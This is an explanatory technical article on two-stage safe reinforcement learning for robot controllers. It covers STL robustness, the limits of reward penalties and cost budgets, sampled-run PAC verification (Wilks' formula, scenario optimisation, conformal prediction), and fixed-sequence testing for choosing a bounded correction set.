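# Two-stage safe reinforcement learning: verifying a controller, then learning a bounded correction to it

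## Controllers, safety specifications and the idea of separating safety from performance

Two-stage safe reinforcement learning uses trial and error to improve a controller, the program that steers a machine, while keeping the machine safe. In the first stage, engineers check that an existing controller keeps the machine safe even when small random disturbances alter its commands. In the second stage, a learning program searches for changes to those commands, no larger than the disturbances, that get the job done faster or better. The approach is meant for robots, vehicles and other physical systems, where a failure during or after learning can injure someone or wreck the machine.

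### The controller and the closed loop

As an example, a small wheeled robot has to cross a room to reach a goal while an obstacle moves through its path. The *state* is the list of numbers that describe the situation at one moment, here the robot's position and heading and the obstacle's position. The *input* is what the motors receive, here a forward speed and a turning rate. A *controller* is a rule u(x) that takes the current state x and returns an input. A simple controller might steer straight at the goal while the way is clear and turn right when the obstacle comes near.

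Many times a second, sensors measure the state, the controller computes an input, the wheels turn, and a new state results:

x(t+1) = g(x(t), u(x(t)), w(t))

Here g stands for the physics of the robot and its surroundings, and w(t) for disturbances such as a slipping wheel or an unexpected move by the obstacle. When each input depends on the current state, the system and its controller form a *closed loop*. An open-loop controller chooses its inputs without measuring the outcome during execution (*Physical AI*, 2026). Suppose the robot sets off with its heading wrong by 0.05 radians, about three degrees. Driving open loop, it is 15 centimetres off its line after three metres, and the error keeps growing. In a closed loop, the controller uses the measured drift to choose its next input, which turns the robot back. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026)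 describes such feedback as the usual way to carry out a planned motion despite disturbances and errors in the model.

Feedback also makes safety harder to judge, because the controller's outputs affect which states it meets next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) illustrates this with a navigating robot. One can verify that the controller never chooses to drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead, even with some sensor noise. The robot could pass that check at every step and still crash, since small errors compound over a long run. It might also turn away from the obstacle into a corner that it cannot leave in time. Safety in this sense is a property of whole runs of the closed loop, so verifying isolated decisions is not enough to establish it.

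### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. In the standard description, which the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, an *agent* interacts with an environment by following a *policy*, a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has observed. A policy is thus a controller under another name. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that grades the result. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, gives the example of a mobile robot that earns a positive reward for getting closer to a door and a negative one for hitting an obstacle. Training adjusts the policy so as to maximise

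E[ r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … ]

where r(t) is the reward at step t, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E denotes the average over all the runs the policy might produce.

To learn which actions earn high reward, the agent has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, which is called *exploration*. Standard algorithms explore by choosing actions partly at random, and they usually start from a random policy, so an untrained robot collides a lot. It learns from these collisions that they reduce its reward. Krasowski notes that random exploration conflicts with any guarantee of safety, and that researchers therefore still train mostly in simulation, which never fully matches the real world.

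The difficulty remains after training, because training maximises an average. Suppose that when the wheeled robot drives through a narrow gap in front of the obstacle, it earns 10 points per run and crashes 1% of the time. A detour earns 8 points and ends in a crash 0.1% of the time, while standing still earns nothing and never causes a crash. If each crash subtracts C points, the average score is 10 − 0.01·C for the gap and 8 − 0.001·C for the detour. The gap therefore scores highest when C is below about 222, the detour when C is between about 222 and 8,000, and standing still when C is above 8,000. With C set to 200, the highest-scoring policy crashes in one run in a hundred on average, even if nobody intended that rate. The calculation also assumes that training finds the highest-scoring policy, which it may not.

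### Stating safety as a formula

A *specification* defines precisely what counts as safe over a whole run, which a penalty of 200 points does not. Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a language for writing specifications about quantities that change over time. Its basic formulas compare a function of the state with a threshold, for instance "the distance to the obstacle is at least 0.4 metres". Temporal operators specify when the comparison must hold. G, for "globally", requires it throughout a time window, and F requires it at some moment in the window. Formulas can be combined using "and", "or", "not" and "implies".

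Suppose the robot must stay within 2 metres of its planned line for the first 2 seconds. Writing e(t) for its distance from the line at time t, the formula is

φ = G[0,2] ( e(t) ≤ 2 )

A run either meets this formula or violates it. STL also supplies a *robustness value*, ρ, which measures by how much. At each moment the robot has a margin of 2 − e(t) metres, and for a "globally" formula ρ is the smallest margin anywhere in the window:

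ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 2 of ( 2 − e(t) )

Here are two runs, measured every half second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance (m) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | |
| Run A, margin (m) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | **0.4** |
| Run B, distance (m) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | |
| Run B, margin (m) | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | **−0.3** |

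Run A meets the specification with 0.4 metres to spare. Run B violates it by 0.3 metres, although its average margin is a comfortable 0.66, since good behaviour at the other four moments earns no credit against the bad one. (Half-second sampling would also miss an excursion that fell between two measurements, so in practice the sampling has to be fine enough for the motion.)

A run satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative, which *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states as a theorem. With a limit such as "at most 2 metres", a run whose largest distance is exactly 2 metres scores zero and still passes, so the test for a pass is ρ ≥ 0. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes the size of ρ as roughly how far the signal could be perturbed before the verdict changed.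 In run A, every distance could have been almost 0.4 metres larger and the robot would still have passed.

Longer formulas need only a few more rules. For F, ρ is the largest margin in the window, because the condition only has to hold once. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. "If the obstacle is near, turn right" therefore gets the larger of two numbers: minus the value of "the obstacle is near", and the value of "the robot is turning right". One reason to use temporal logic is that it can express rules like this. As Krasowski points out, safety for a vehicle often includes obeying traffic rules. A robot that swerves left when the rule requires a right turn has violated the specification even if it hits nothing. When a formula mixes metres with radians per second, the sign of ρ remains reliable, but its size depends on the choice of units.

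### Where a penalty or a cost budget falls short

The simplest way to put a safety specification into the learning objective is to subtract a fixed penalty for each violation, as in the robot example above. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is the wrong default whenever the requirement is non-negotiable. The penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between safety and performance but not the resulting level of safety, so finding a coefficient that gives an acceptable level can take repeated full training runs.

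Sometimes no penalty coefficient works, as Ramirez and colleagues show with a problem small enough to solve on paper. The task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit, say 0.5. The right answer is x = π/6, where the sine is exactly 0.5 and the cosine about 0.87. The penalty version drops the limit and minimises cos(x) + c·sin(x) instead. The graph of that sum arches upward between the two ends of the interval, so its lowest point is always at an end. The sum equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. The minimum is therefore at π/2 when c is below 1, where the sine is twice the limit, and at 0 when c is above 1, where the sine is far inside the limit but the cosine takes its worst value. Tuning c moves the solution from one end to the other and never to π/6, much as the robot jumps from gap to detour to standing still. Ramirez and colleagues exempt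 penalties for mild preferences, where the designer wants a trade.

Krasowski reports that most research on safe reinforcement learning builds safety into the reward. Another prominent approach gives each run a separate *cost*, which adds up the unsafe events. The agent must then maximise reward while keeping the expected cost within a limit d. A common way to enforce the limit is a penalty coefficient that rises during training while the average cost exceeds d and falls otherwise. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot arms to handle objects among obstacles, uses this method because training with a fixed penalty can still favour high-reward runs that exceed the limit. It raises the coefficient whenever the average predicted cost of a batch of 16 simulated runs exceeds 0.2. On a benchmark with obstacles near the target object, its share of runs that finished the task without a collision was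 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method.

That is an improvement, but the budget still limits only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with a budget of 25 that incurs no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is within budget, yet one run in ten costs four times the budget. The self-adjusting coefficient does not help, because it responds only to the mean and so treats this policy like one that costs 10 every time. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the same criticism of expected-cost limits, which a policy can meet by offsetting rare catastrophes with many safe runs.

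Tetteh and Fleming trained policies with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks and ran each finished policy 100 times. The ten worst runs had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On the one task that all five algorithms attempted, three earned high returns of about 25, but their mean costs were 47 to 52, above the budget they had been trained to meet on average. Another algorithm brought its mean cost under the budget, to 19, but its return fell to 2.9 and its ten worst runs still averaged 139. Four stricter kinds of constraint did no better on that task. The more heavily they penalised cost, the closer the return came to zero, and the worst runs were still far over budget.

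Results were better on two simulated locomotion tasks, where the cost counts the steps on which a robot exceeds a speed limit. Several methods brought the worst tenth of runs within budget and kept their return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this happens when runs that are both safe and rewarding are common enough to learn from. Each navigation result comes from only one to four training runs, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. The study still establishes that a budget inside the objective can leave dangerous runs in place, and that a user who looks only at the average cost will not notice them.

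### Dealing with safety first

In all of these methods, a single training process has to balance safety and performance, and the safety of the outcome depends on where that process stops. The alternative is to handle safety separately, an idea that predates the recent wave of learned control. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (2011) uses two models of the same system. A statistical model, updated from data, is used to choose inputs that perform well, and a cruder model with known error bounds is used to check that those inputs keep the system stable. The check does not rely on the statistical model, however inaccurate that model is. Runtime safety filters, such as those analysed in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), also separate the two tasks by blocking unsafe actions while the system operates.

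Krasowski sorts safe reinforcement learning into methods with soft constraints, which include the penalties and budgets above, methods with probabilistic guarantees, and methods with hard guarantees that hold in every case. In her example, a vehicle crosses the path of a moving obstacle. Under soft constraints it clips the obstacle slightly, while under a hard guarantee it slows down to let the obstacle pass and reaches its goal later. Hard guarantees usually require an explicit model of the system. Verifying a learned policy in advance also means verifying it again each time training updates it. A controller that stays fixed throughout the learning avoids this repetition, which makes it an attractive thing to verify first.

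Krasowski, Akella, Ames and Althoff built their procedure around an existing controller of this kind, the *base controller*. They first posted the procedure in December 2022 and published it at the 2023 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. The base controller may be a *black box*, meaning that one can run it but not inspect it. The procedure adds random disturbances from a bounded *expansion set* E to the base controller's inputs, runs the closed loop repeatedly, and computes the robustness value of each run. A sampling theorem then bounds how often a new run would have a lower value than the lowest one observed. Next, an agent learns corrections, also restricted to E, to add to the base controller's inputs, using a reward based only on performance. Finally, the procedure applies the same check to the base controller and the trained agent together. The guarantee is probabilistic and requires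 no explicit model of the system.

The first version of the paper described two independent steps, safety verification and performance improvement. The published version has three, because the final check of the learned controller is now a separate step.

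## Checking a black-box controller from sampled runs

The procedure of Krasowski, Akella, Ames and Althoff begins and ends with the same statistical test, the *sampled-run check*. It requires only that someone can run the controller many times and record what happens. The engineer first fixes a probability distribution for everything that varies between runs, such as the robot's starting position, the obstacle's path and the sensor noise. The engineer then takes N independent runs from that distribution, computes the robustness value ρ of each, and keeps the lowest, ρ_min. For any ε between 0 and 1, the following holds:

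*With confidence at least 1 − (1 − ε)^N, a new run from the same distribution has ρ ≥ ρ_min with probability at least 1 − ε.*

If ρ_min is zero or more, a new run meets the specification with probability at least 1 − ε. If ρ_min is negative, the guarantee still holds but only limits how badly most runs can violate the specification.

To prove this, we rank all possible runs from worst to best. Starting from the worst, we mark runs until their total probability reaches ε, and we call the robustness value at that point r. If several runs tie at r, we mark them all, so the marked runs may total more than ε, but the runs scoring strictly below r still total at most ε. If at least one of the N test runs is marked, then ρ_min is at most r, so a new run scores below ρ_min with probability at most ε, as the guarantee requires. The guarantee can therefore fail only if all N test runs are unmarked.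 Each is unmarked with probability at most 1 − ε, and the runs are independent, so all N are unmarked with probability at most (1 − ε)^N.

ε bounds the probability that a future run scores below ρ_min, while the confidence describes how reliably the test produces a ρ_min for which that bound holds. With N = 50 and ε = 0.05, the confidence is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92.3%. If an engineer repeated the whole 50-run test many times, at most 7.7% of the repetitions would give a ρ_min that is too optimistic, meaning that more than 5% of future runs would score below it. The engineer could not tell which repetitions these were. The 92.3% is not the probability that the controller is safe. Statisticians call a guarantee with both an error bound and a confidence level *probably approximately correct*, or PAC.

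The controller also has to stay the same throughout the test. If an engineer adjusts it after a bad run, the test needs N new runs. Testing several controllers until one passes also weakens the guarantee.

### The derivation from scenario optimisation

Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, reached the same bound through scenario optimisation. This method deals with problems in which a solution must satisfy a constraint for every possible disturbance, usually infinitely many. It samples N of the constraints, finds the best solution for those, and bounds the probability that another random constraint rules that solution out. For a convex problem with d decision variables, a theorem by Campi and Garatti from 2008 limits the chance that this probability exceeds ε to at most

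sum over i = 0, …, d − 1 of (N choose i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i)

To apply the theorem, Akella and colleagues look for the smallest number ζ that is at least as large as −ρ for every run. With N sampled runs, the solution is the largest −ρ among them, which is −ρ_min. Since ζ is the only decision variable, d equals 1 and the sum reduces to its first term, (1 − ε)^N. Finding both a lower and an upper limit on ρ would require two variables, which would add the second term to the sum. With 59 runs and ε = 0.05, the chance of a misleading result would then rise from 4.8% to 19.9%.

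Akella and colleagues interpret the result as a bound on *Value-at-Risk*, a measure from finance. The Value-at-Risk at level ε is the smallest threshold that a loss stays at or below with probability at least 1 − ε. If the loss is −ρ, the largest loss in N runs is an upper bound on the Value-at-Risk, with the confidence given above.

They tested the bound on three known distributions (uniform, normal and chi-squared) at four values of ε from 0.01 to 0.001. They ran 30 trials for each combination of distribution and ε, using 5,000 samples per trial, and calculated the comparison value from a separate 50,000 samples. The bound held in all 360 trials. Only the trials at ε = 0.001 could realistically have failed, since the maximum failure rate under the theorem is about 0.7% there and less than one in a million at the other levels. Even 90 trials without a failure at ε = 0.001 are unsurprising.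 The test therefore confirms that the calculation works as intended, but the reason to accept the theorem is its proof.

A second test used a simulation of the Robotarium, a laboratory where small wheeled robots share an arena. Three robots had to reach their goals within 30 seconds while staying at least 0.15 metres apart. Akella and colleagues chose ε = 0.0275 and a confidence of 99.9999%, which requires 496 runs. They used 500. The lowest robustness value was 0.0103, just within the safe range. Of 20,000 further runs, 0.13% had lower values, far below the permitted 2.75%. They then repeated the 500-run test 50 times, and the share of new runs below the certified value never exceeded 1.14%.

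In at least one of those repetitions, however, the lowest value was −2.26, a clear violation. The same controller can therefore pass one test and fail another. If 0.13% of runs score below 0.0103, about half of batches of 500 runs will contain one. A pass supports the stated bound on the violation probability but does not rule out violations.

### How many runs are enough

For a desired confidence c, solving the formula for N gives

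N ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − ε)

| Violation probability ε | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |
| 0.000001 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | about 13.8 million |

Cutting the chance of a misleading test from one in twenty to one in a million takes fewer than five times as many runs. Lowering ε increases N much faster, because N grows in proportion to 1/ε and is roughly 3/ε at 95% confidence. If each run takes 30 seconds, the 59 runs needed for ε = 0.05 take half an hour and the 2,995 needed for ε = 0.001 take about 25 hours, while the three million needed for ε = 0.000001 would occupy one robot for almost three years. Very small values of ε are therefore practical only in simulation, and the guarantee then applies to the simulator rather than the robot.

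*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), the paper that sets out the procedure, uses ε = 0.05 and N = 50, nine runs fewer than the 59 needed for 95% confidence. This is a modest standard for a machine that can injure someone, because a robot that makes 100 such runs a day could violate its specification five times a day on average and still be within the bound.

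Nuclear engineers have long used the same arithmetic, which they call Wilks' formula. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* credits the statistician Samuel Wilks with the first satisfactory way to set such limits without knowing the distribution. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought the formula into the field in the early 1990s. The field's standard sample sizes include the same 59, 299 and 459. In reactor analysis, a run is typically one execution of a simulation code with randomly chosen inputs.

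### Why the dimension drops out, and what that hides

The formula does not include the number of state variables or the size of the controller, because the check reduces each run to a single number and the proof depends only on how often that number falls in the worst part of its distribution. When Akella and colleagues doubled the number of robots from three to six, they kept N at 500. Over 50 repetitions, the largest share of new runs below the certified value was 1.46%, again within the permitted 2.75%.

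One limitation is that ε is an average over the distribution of starting conditions. If the engineer samples them uniformly and nothing else in a run is random, then ε bounds the fraction of the starting region, by volume, from which the controller fails. Those failures may all lie close together. A toy example in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) shows how easily a test can miss them. It divides the possible inputs of a device into 2,500 cells, of which a small cluster in the centre violates the safety limit. When a test of 90 random cells was repeated 100 times, 45 of the tests found no violation and only 9 found an alarming one. A 45% miss rate corresponds to a little under 1% of the cells being unsafe. With that fraction of unsafe cells, a 59-run test would miss all of them about six times in ten. This is consistent with the theorem, because 59 clean runs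 are evidence only that the violation probability is below 5%.

*Statistical considerations on safety analysis* makes the related complaint that a second search often finds a worse extreme than the first. This is expected because, if ties are negligible, a second batch of equal size has a 50% chance, by symmetry, of containing a worse value than any in the first. Most new runs will do at least as well as the observed minimum, but that minimum may not be the worst the system can do.

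When runs also involve random disturbances, a single ε can be the same for a controller that fails 5% of the time from every start and one that always fails from 5% of the starts. The difference matters to a user who operates in that 5%. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses two separate numbers: the fraction of states that count as safe, and the probability that the system stays within bounds for one more step from such a state. One of the paper's methods tries many disturbances from each sampled state, which requires a simulator or some other way to return to the same state. Without such repeats, applying Markov's inequality to the average still gives a bound, but a weak one. An overall violation probability of 5% implies only that at most half of the starting states have a failure chance of 10% or more.

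The average also depends on how often each situation comes up in the test. Suppose a robot always fails when the obstacle comes from the left, and this happens in 1% of test runs. A 59-run test will show no failures more than half the time. In a building where obstacles come from the left half the time, the robot will fail in half its runs. The certificate is still correct for the test distribution, but it doesn't apply to the distribution in the building.

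ε also doesn't measure how severe the remaining violations are. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to averages and to risk measures that take severity into account. This requires a known limit on how bad a run can be. If the lowest observed robustness is 0.2 and no run can score below −3, then with ε = 0.05 the average robustness is at least 0.95 · 0.2 − 0.05 · 3 = 0.04, with the same confidence as before. Without a known limit, rare runs could pull the average down to any value.

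### What a proof over all states would add

A proof of safety instead shows that ρ is at least zero for every starting condition in a given set and every disturbance in another. It involves neither ε nor a confidence level, and it does not depend on how often a situation arises. Such a proof usually needs a model of the system. It also gets harder over long runs, because methods that calculate which states a system can reach under a neural-network controller must overestimate them, and the overestimate grows with time. Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long horizons as an open problem for verification, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly exaggerate them.

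One might hope to turn a sampled guarantee into a proof by adding an assumption, for instance that ρ cannot change faster than some rate L as the starting state changes (a *Lipschitz bound*). Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, show why this rarely pays. They consider starting states spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and let the violation form a cone-shaped spike with slope L. A spike whose base takes up a fraction ε of the ball can have a height of

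L · ε^(1/d)

For ε = 0.001 and L = 1, the spike can reach a height of 0.03 in two dimensions and 0.56 in twelve. The certified fraction is the same in both cases, but the worst violation it allows is almost 18 times as large in twelve dimensions. Guaranteeing that no violation is deeper than γ requires at least about (L/γ)^d samples. With L = 1 and γ = 0.1, that is 100 samples in two dimensions and a trillion in twelve. Dietrich and colleagues add that anyone who knows L can often calculate a conventional guarantee without random sampling.

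Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, found the same obstacle for a related task, mapping all the states that a system can be in after a time T. An estimate that captures 99.9% of the probability can still miss a thin region far from everything else. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, locating every reachable state to within a distance r takes (e^(LT)/r)^n samples, where n is the number of state variables and L limits how fast nearby trajectories separate. In six dimensions, halving r multiplies the number of samples by 64. Liu and colleagues prove that no estimator using independent samples can avoid this growth on every system in the class they study. Choosing the starting states adversarially, to seek out the edges of the reachable set, reduced the error in their experiments but not the dependence on dimension. (The proof does not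 cover adaptive sampling of this kind.)

The sampled-run check avoids this difficulty because it does not search for the worst case. Its 59 runs are enough, in any dimension, to support a claim about most runs, but no realistic number of runs could extend that claim to all of them.

### When some runs fail

One failed run makes ρ_min negative, so the basic check can no longer certify safety. The engineer can instead count the failures. Suppose k of N runs violate the specification, and let β be the accepted chance of a misleading result. The upper bound on the violation probability is the largest p for which k or fewer failures would still occur with probability at least β:

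sum over j = 0, …, k of (N choose j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(N − j) ≥ β

With no failures, the left side is (1 − p)^N, and the result agrees with the original theorem. With one failure in 59 runs and β = 0.05, the bound rises from 5% to 7.8%. Keeping it at 5% takes 93 runs if one of them fails and 124 if two do. The engineer has to choose the number of runs beforehand. Someone who starts with 59 and extends the test to 93 only after seeing a failure gets two chances to pass, which lowers the true confidence below 95%.

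Dietrich and colleagues call this the *holdout method*, because it tests an estimate on data not used to construct it. In one example, they calculated a tube that was supposed to contain a system's trajectories and tested it on 1,500 new ones. Of these, 138 (9.2%) left the tube. With β set to one in a billion, the upper bound was 14.4%.

One can also certify the second-lowest or third-lowest robustness value instead of the lowest. With 93 runs, there is 95% confidence that a new run's robustness will be at least the second-lowest value with probability at least 95%. The rank must be fixed in advance. Because it must also be a whole number, the confidence usually exceeds its target. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) calls this a major limitation of Wilks' method, since the limits are often more extreme than necessary.

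### Conformal prediction and other recent certificates

Much current work on statistical verification uses *conformal prediction*, which also sorts the results of test runs and takes one of them as a limit. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), explains that this method can produce a limit for a failure probability of 5% from as few as 19 runs. The sampled-run check needs 59. Conformal prediction needs fewer because its standard guarantee averages over the test runs as well as the new run. Of 20 independent runs, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the twentieth is worse than the other 19 with probability 5%. For a particular batch of 19, however, the violation probability may be well above 5%. The theorem's formula allows it to exceed 5% in up to 0.95^19, or 38%, of batches. A guarantee about the particular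 batch is more useful to someone who will test once and then deploy the controller for years. The survey describes versions of conformal prediction that provide one, but they require a stricter limit or more data.

*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares the main methods and shows that scenario optimisation and conformal prediction can give identical bounds when their parameters match. Conformal prediction requires the user to choose the error rate before seeing the data, but some earlier work mistakenly based it on the observed number of failures. Correcting this mistake makes the conformal bound looser than the holdout bound. On a simulated oscillator with 1,500 test runs, the conformal bound averaged 2.8% and the holdout bound 2.3%. With 15,000 runs, they averaged 0.84% and 0.73%. The paper recommends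 the holdout method for tight bounds with few assumptions, and scenario optimisation when the same data must also be used to construct the set. Checking a fixed controller against a fixed specification is simpler, because counting failures is enough.

If the specification changes, the robustness values must be recomputed, possibly from new runs. *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich et al., 2025) avoids this by first estimating, with a PAC guarantee, where the system will be at each moment. It then calculates the range of robustness values that a given STL formula could have within that estimate. For a simulated quadrotor, this took 0.4 seconds, against 6.6 seconds for sampling the robustness directly. Direct sampling gave a narrower range (0.063 to 0.120, against 0.035 to 0.131) and a lower violation bound (2.2%, against 9.1%). It is therefore the better choice for checking a single formula, but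 the reusable estimate is more useful for a ship that must re-evaluate traffic rules at every encounter.

All these guarantees assume that deployment resembles the test. *Robust conformal prediction*, which Lindemann and colleagues also review, relaxes this assumption by allowing the two distributions to differ up to a stated distance. The limit becomes more conservative as that distance grows. The user has to supply the distance and can't determine it from the test runs alone. If it is too large, the limit becomes infinite and no longer guarantees anything.

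## Randomising the controller's inputs and choosing the size of the allowed set

The sampled-run check can certify a controller as it stands, but an agent that is going to change the controller's inputs needs some room around them. Krasowski and colleagues therefore apply the check to a disturbed version of the base controller. At every time step, the base controller computes its input, a random number generator draws a disturbance ξ uniformly from the expansion set E, and the machine receives the sum of the two:

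x(t+1) = g( x(t), u(x(t)) + ξ(t), w(t) ), with ξ(t) uniform on E

Suppose E lets the wheeled robot's forward speed change by up to ±0.02 m/s and its turning rate by up to ±0.03 rad/s. If the base controller outputs 0.200 m/s and 0.500 rad/s, and the random draw is +0.013 m/s and −0.021 rad/s, the motors receive 0.213 m/s and 0.479 rad/s. The robot then reaches a slightly different state than it would have undisturbed. The base controller responds to that state, and a new draw alters its response. The check therefore also tests whether the base controller can recover from the small errors these disturbances cause.

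Each run has a random starting state, drawn uniformly from the possible states, and a random sequence of disturbances. A ten-second run at 30 steps per second uses 300 draws of two numbers each, but this does not change the number of runs needed. If 59 runs all meet the specification, then with 95% confidence a new run, with its own random starting state and disturbances, will meet it with probability at least 95%.

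This statement applies to randomly drawn sequences. It does not necessarily hold for an agent that chooses its corrections deliberately, so the procedure checks the trained agent separately. It also does not cover the base controller without disturbances, because random jitter can occasionally help, for instance by freeing a robot that has stopped exactly midway between two equally good ways round an obstacle. Krasowski and colleagues checked their base controller both with and without the disturbances.

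### Enlarging the set step by step

A larger E gives the agent more scope to improve performance, but it also makes the check harder to pass. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* proposes a simple search for a suitable size. The engineer supplies an initial set E_init, with one interval per input, and a vector Δf of fractions by which the intervals grow. The sets to be tested are

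E_i = (1 + i·Δf) · E_init, for i = 0, 1, 2, …

where the multiplication applies to each input separately. The algorithm runs the check on E_init. If the lowest robustness value is zero or more, it tests the next set, and it continues until a set fails. It then returns the last set that passed. If E_init itself fails, the engineer has to supply a smaller one.

The table shows an invented ladder of four sets for the wheeled robot. E_init is ±0.01 m/s and ±0.02 rad/s, Δf is (1, 0.5), and each test uses 59 runs with ε = 0.05. The fourth column shows what one engineer might observe. The last three columns depend on the true violation probabilities, which the engineer does not know.

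| Set | Speed (m/s) | Turning (rad/s) | Lowest ρ in 59 runs | True violation probability | Chance of passing if tested | Chance that the algorithm returns this set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.01 | ±0.02 | 0.21 | 0.1% | 94% | 28% |
| 2 | ±0.02 | ±0.03 | 0.12 | 0.6% | 70% | 46% |
| 3 | ±0.03 | ±0.04 | −0.05 | 2% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | ±0.04 | ±0.05 | not tested | 7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |

This engineer gets set 2 after 177 runs. Set 3 would have been acceptable, since its violation probability of 2% is below the 5% limit, but a single violation in 59 runs ends the search. Even set 1 fails in 6% of searches. The algorithm therefore tends to return a smaller set than necessary. Allowing a few violations reduces this tendency. The 124-run test, which tolerates two, would raise set 3's chance of passing from 30% to 55%.

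In the published experiment, E_init was ±0.0002 m/s and ±0.005 rad/s, and Δf was (10, 1). One enlargement gives ±0.0022 m/s and ±0.01 rad/s, which Krasowski and colleagues report as ±0.002 and ±0.01. The next set, ±0.0042 m/s and ±0.015 rad/s, must have failed, because the search ends only when a set fails.

The wording of the specification probably caused that failure. When the robot evades the obstacle, it has to turn in a prescribed direction until it has turned far enough, and then it may drive straight. "Straight" allows a turning rate of up to 0.01 rad/s either way, because a randomly disturbed robot could never hold a rate of exactly zero. If the base controller outputs zero and the disturbance can reach 0.015 rad/s, the robot turns too fast in the wrong direction in one step out of six on average. It has an 84% chance of violating the rule within ten steps (a third of a second).

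The algorithm enlarges both intervals together, so a failure caused by the turning rate also stops the speed interval from growing. An engineer who foresaw this could plan a sequence of sets that holds the turning interval at ±0.01 rad/s from some point on and enlarges only the speed interval. This may well be worthwhile, because the published set is very small. A constant correction of 0.002 m/s changes the distance driven over ten seconds by 2 centimetres.

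### Repeated testing and the confidence level

Each test has some chance of passing an unsafe set, meaning one whose violation probability exceeds ε. With 59 runs and ε = 0.05, that chance is at most 4.8%. If an engineer tested four unsafe sets regardless of the earlier results, the chance that at least one passed could reach 18%.

Stopping at the first failure prevents this build-up. The algorithm tests the sets in order, so it can certify an unsafe set only if the first unsafe set on the ladder passes its test, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. The confidence for the whole search is therefore the same as for a single test, however long the ladder is. In the invented example, the search certifies an unsafe set only 0.3% of the time, because it rarely reaches set 4.

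Statisticians call this *fixed-sequence testing*. The US drug regulator, the FDA, describes it in its guidance on clinical trials that measure several outcomes. Researchers must fix the order of the tests beforehand and stop at the first failure. In the FDA's example, the first outcome has a p-value of 0.59, which is no evidence of an effect, and the second has a p-value of 0.001, which is strong evidence. The second still does not count as statistically significant, because ignoring the first failure would bring back the problem of repeated testing. Similarly, an engineer whose third set has failed cannot certify the fourth by testing it next.

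In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) use fixed-sequence testing to choose settings for machine learning models, and prove that it works for any order chosen without looking at the test data, even when all the tests share the same data. In a simulator, an engineer can therefore reuse the same starting states for every set and scale up the same random disturbances, as long as the runs within each test are independent. The order affects only how far the search gets. Going from small to large makes sense because violations usually become more common as disturbances grow. If they always do, certifying one set also certifies every smaller one. *Testing for a treatment effect in a selected subgroup* applies the same logic to patients ranked by a biomarker, starting with those most likely to benefit.

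Restarting with a smaller E_init after a failure, however, gives the base controller another chance to pass by luck. Suppose it violates the specification in 6% of runs, however small the disturbances are. Each 59-run test then has a 2.6% chance of passing, and over ten attempts with new runs the chance of at least one pass is 23%. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points but divide the permitted error by the number of points. With up to three starts and an overall confidence of 95%, each test may wrongly pass a controller at most 1.7% of the time, which takes 80 runs instead of 59. The same correction applies if the engineer switches to another base controller after a failure.

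Exploratory runs require no correction to the confidence level if the engineer discards them before the real test. The engineer can use any number of them to choose E_init and Δf, then test successively larger sets with new runs. The published experiment's confidence of 92.3% applies to the whole search if Krasowski and colleagues fixed E_init and Δf in advance.

The argument also relies on a fixed passing mark, a robustness value of zero. It supports the claim that set 2 has a violation probability of at most 5%, but not the stronger claim that 95% of new runs will score at least 0.12, the lowest value observed. An engineer who wants to certify such a margin should test the returned set again with new runs.

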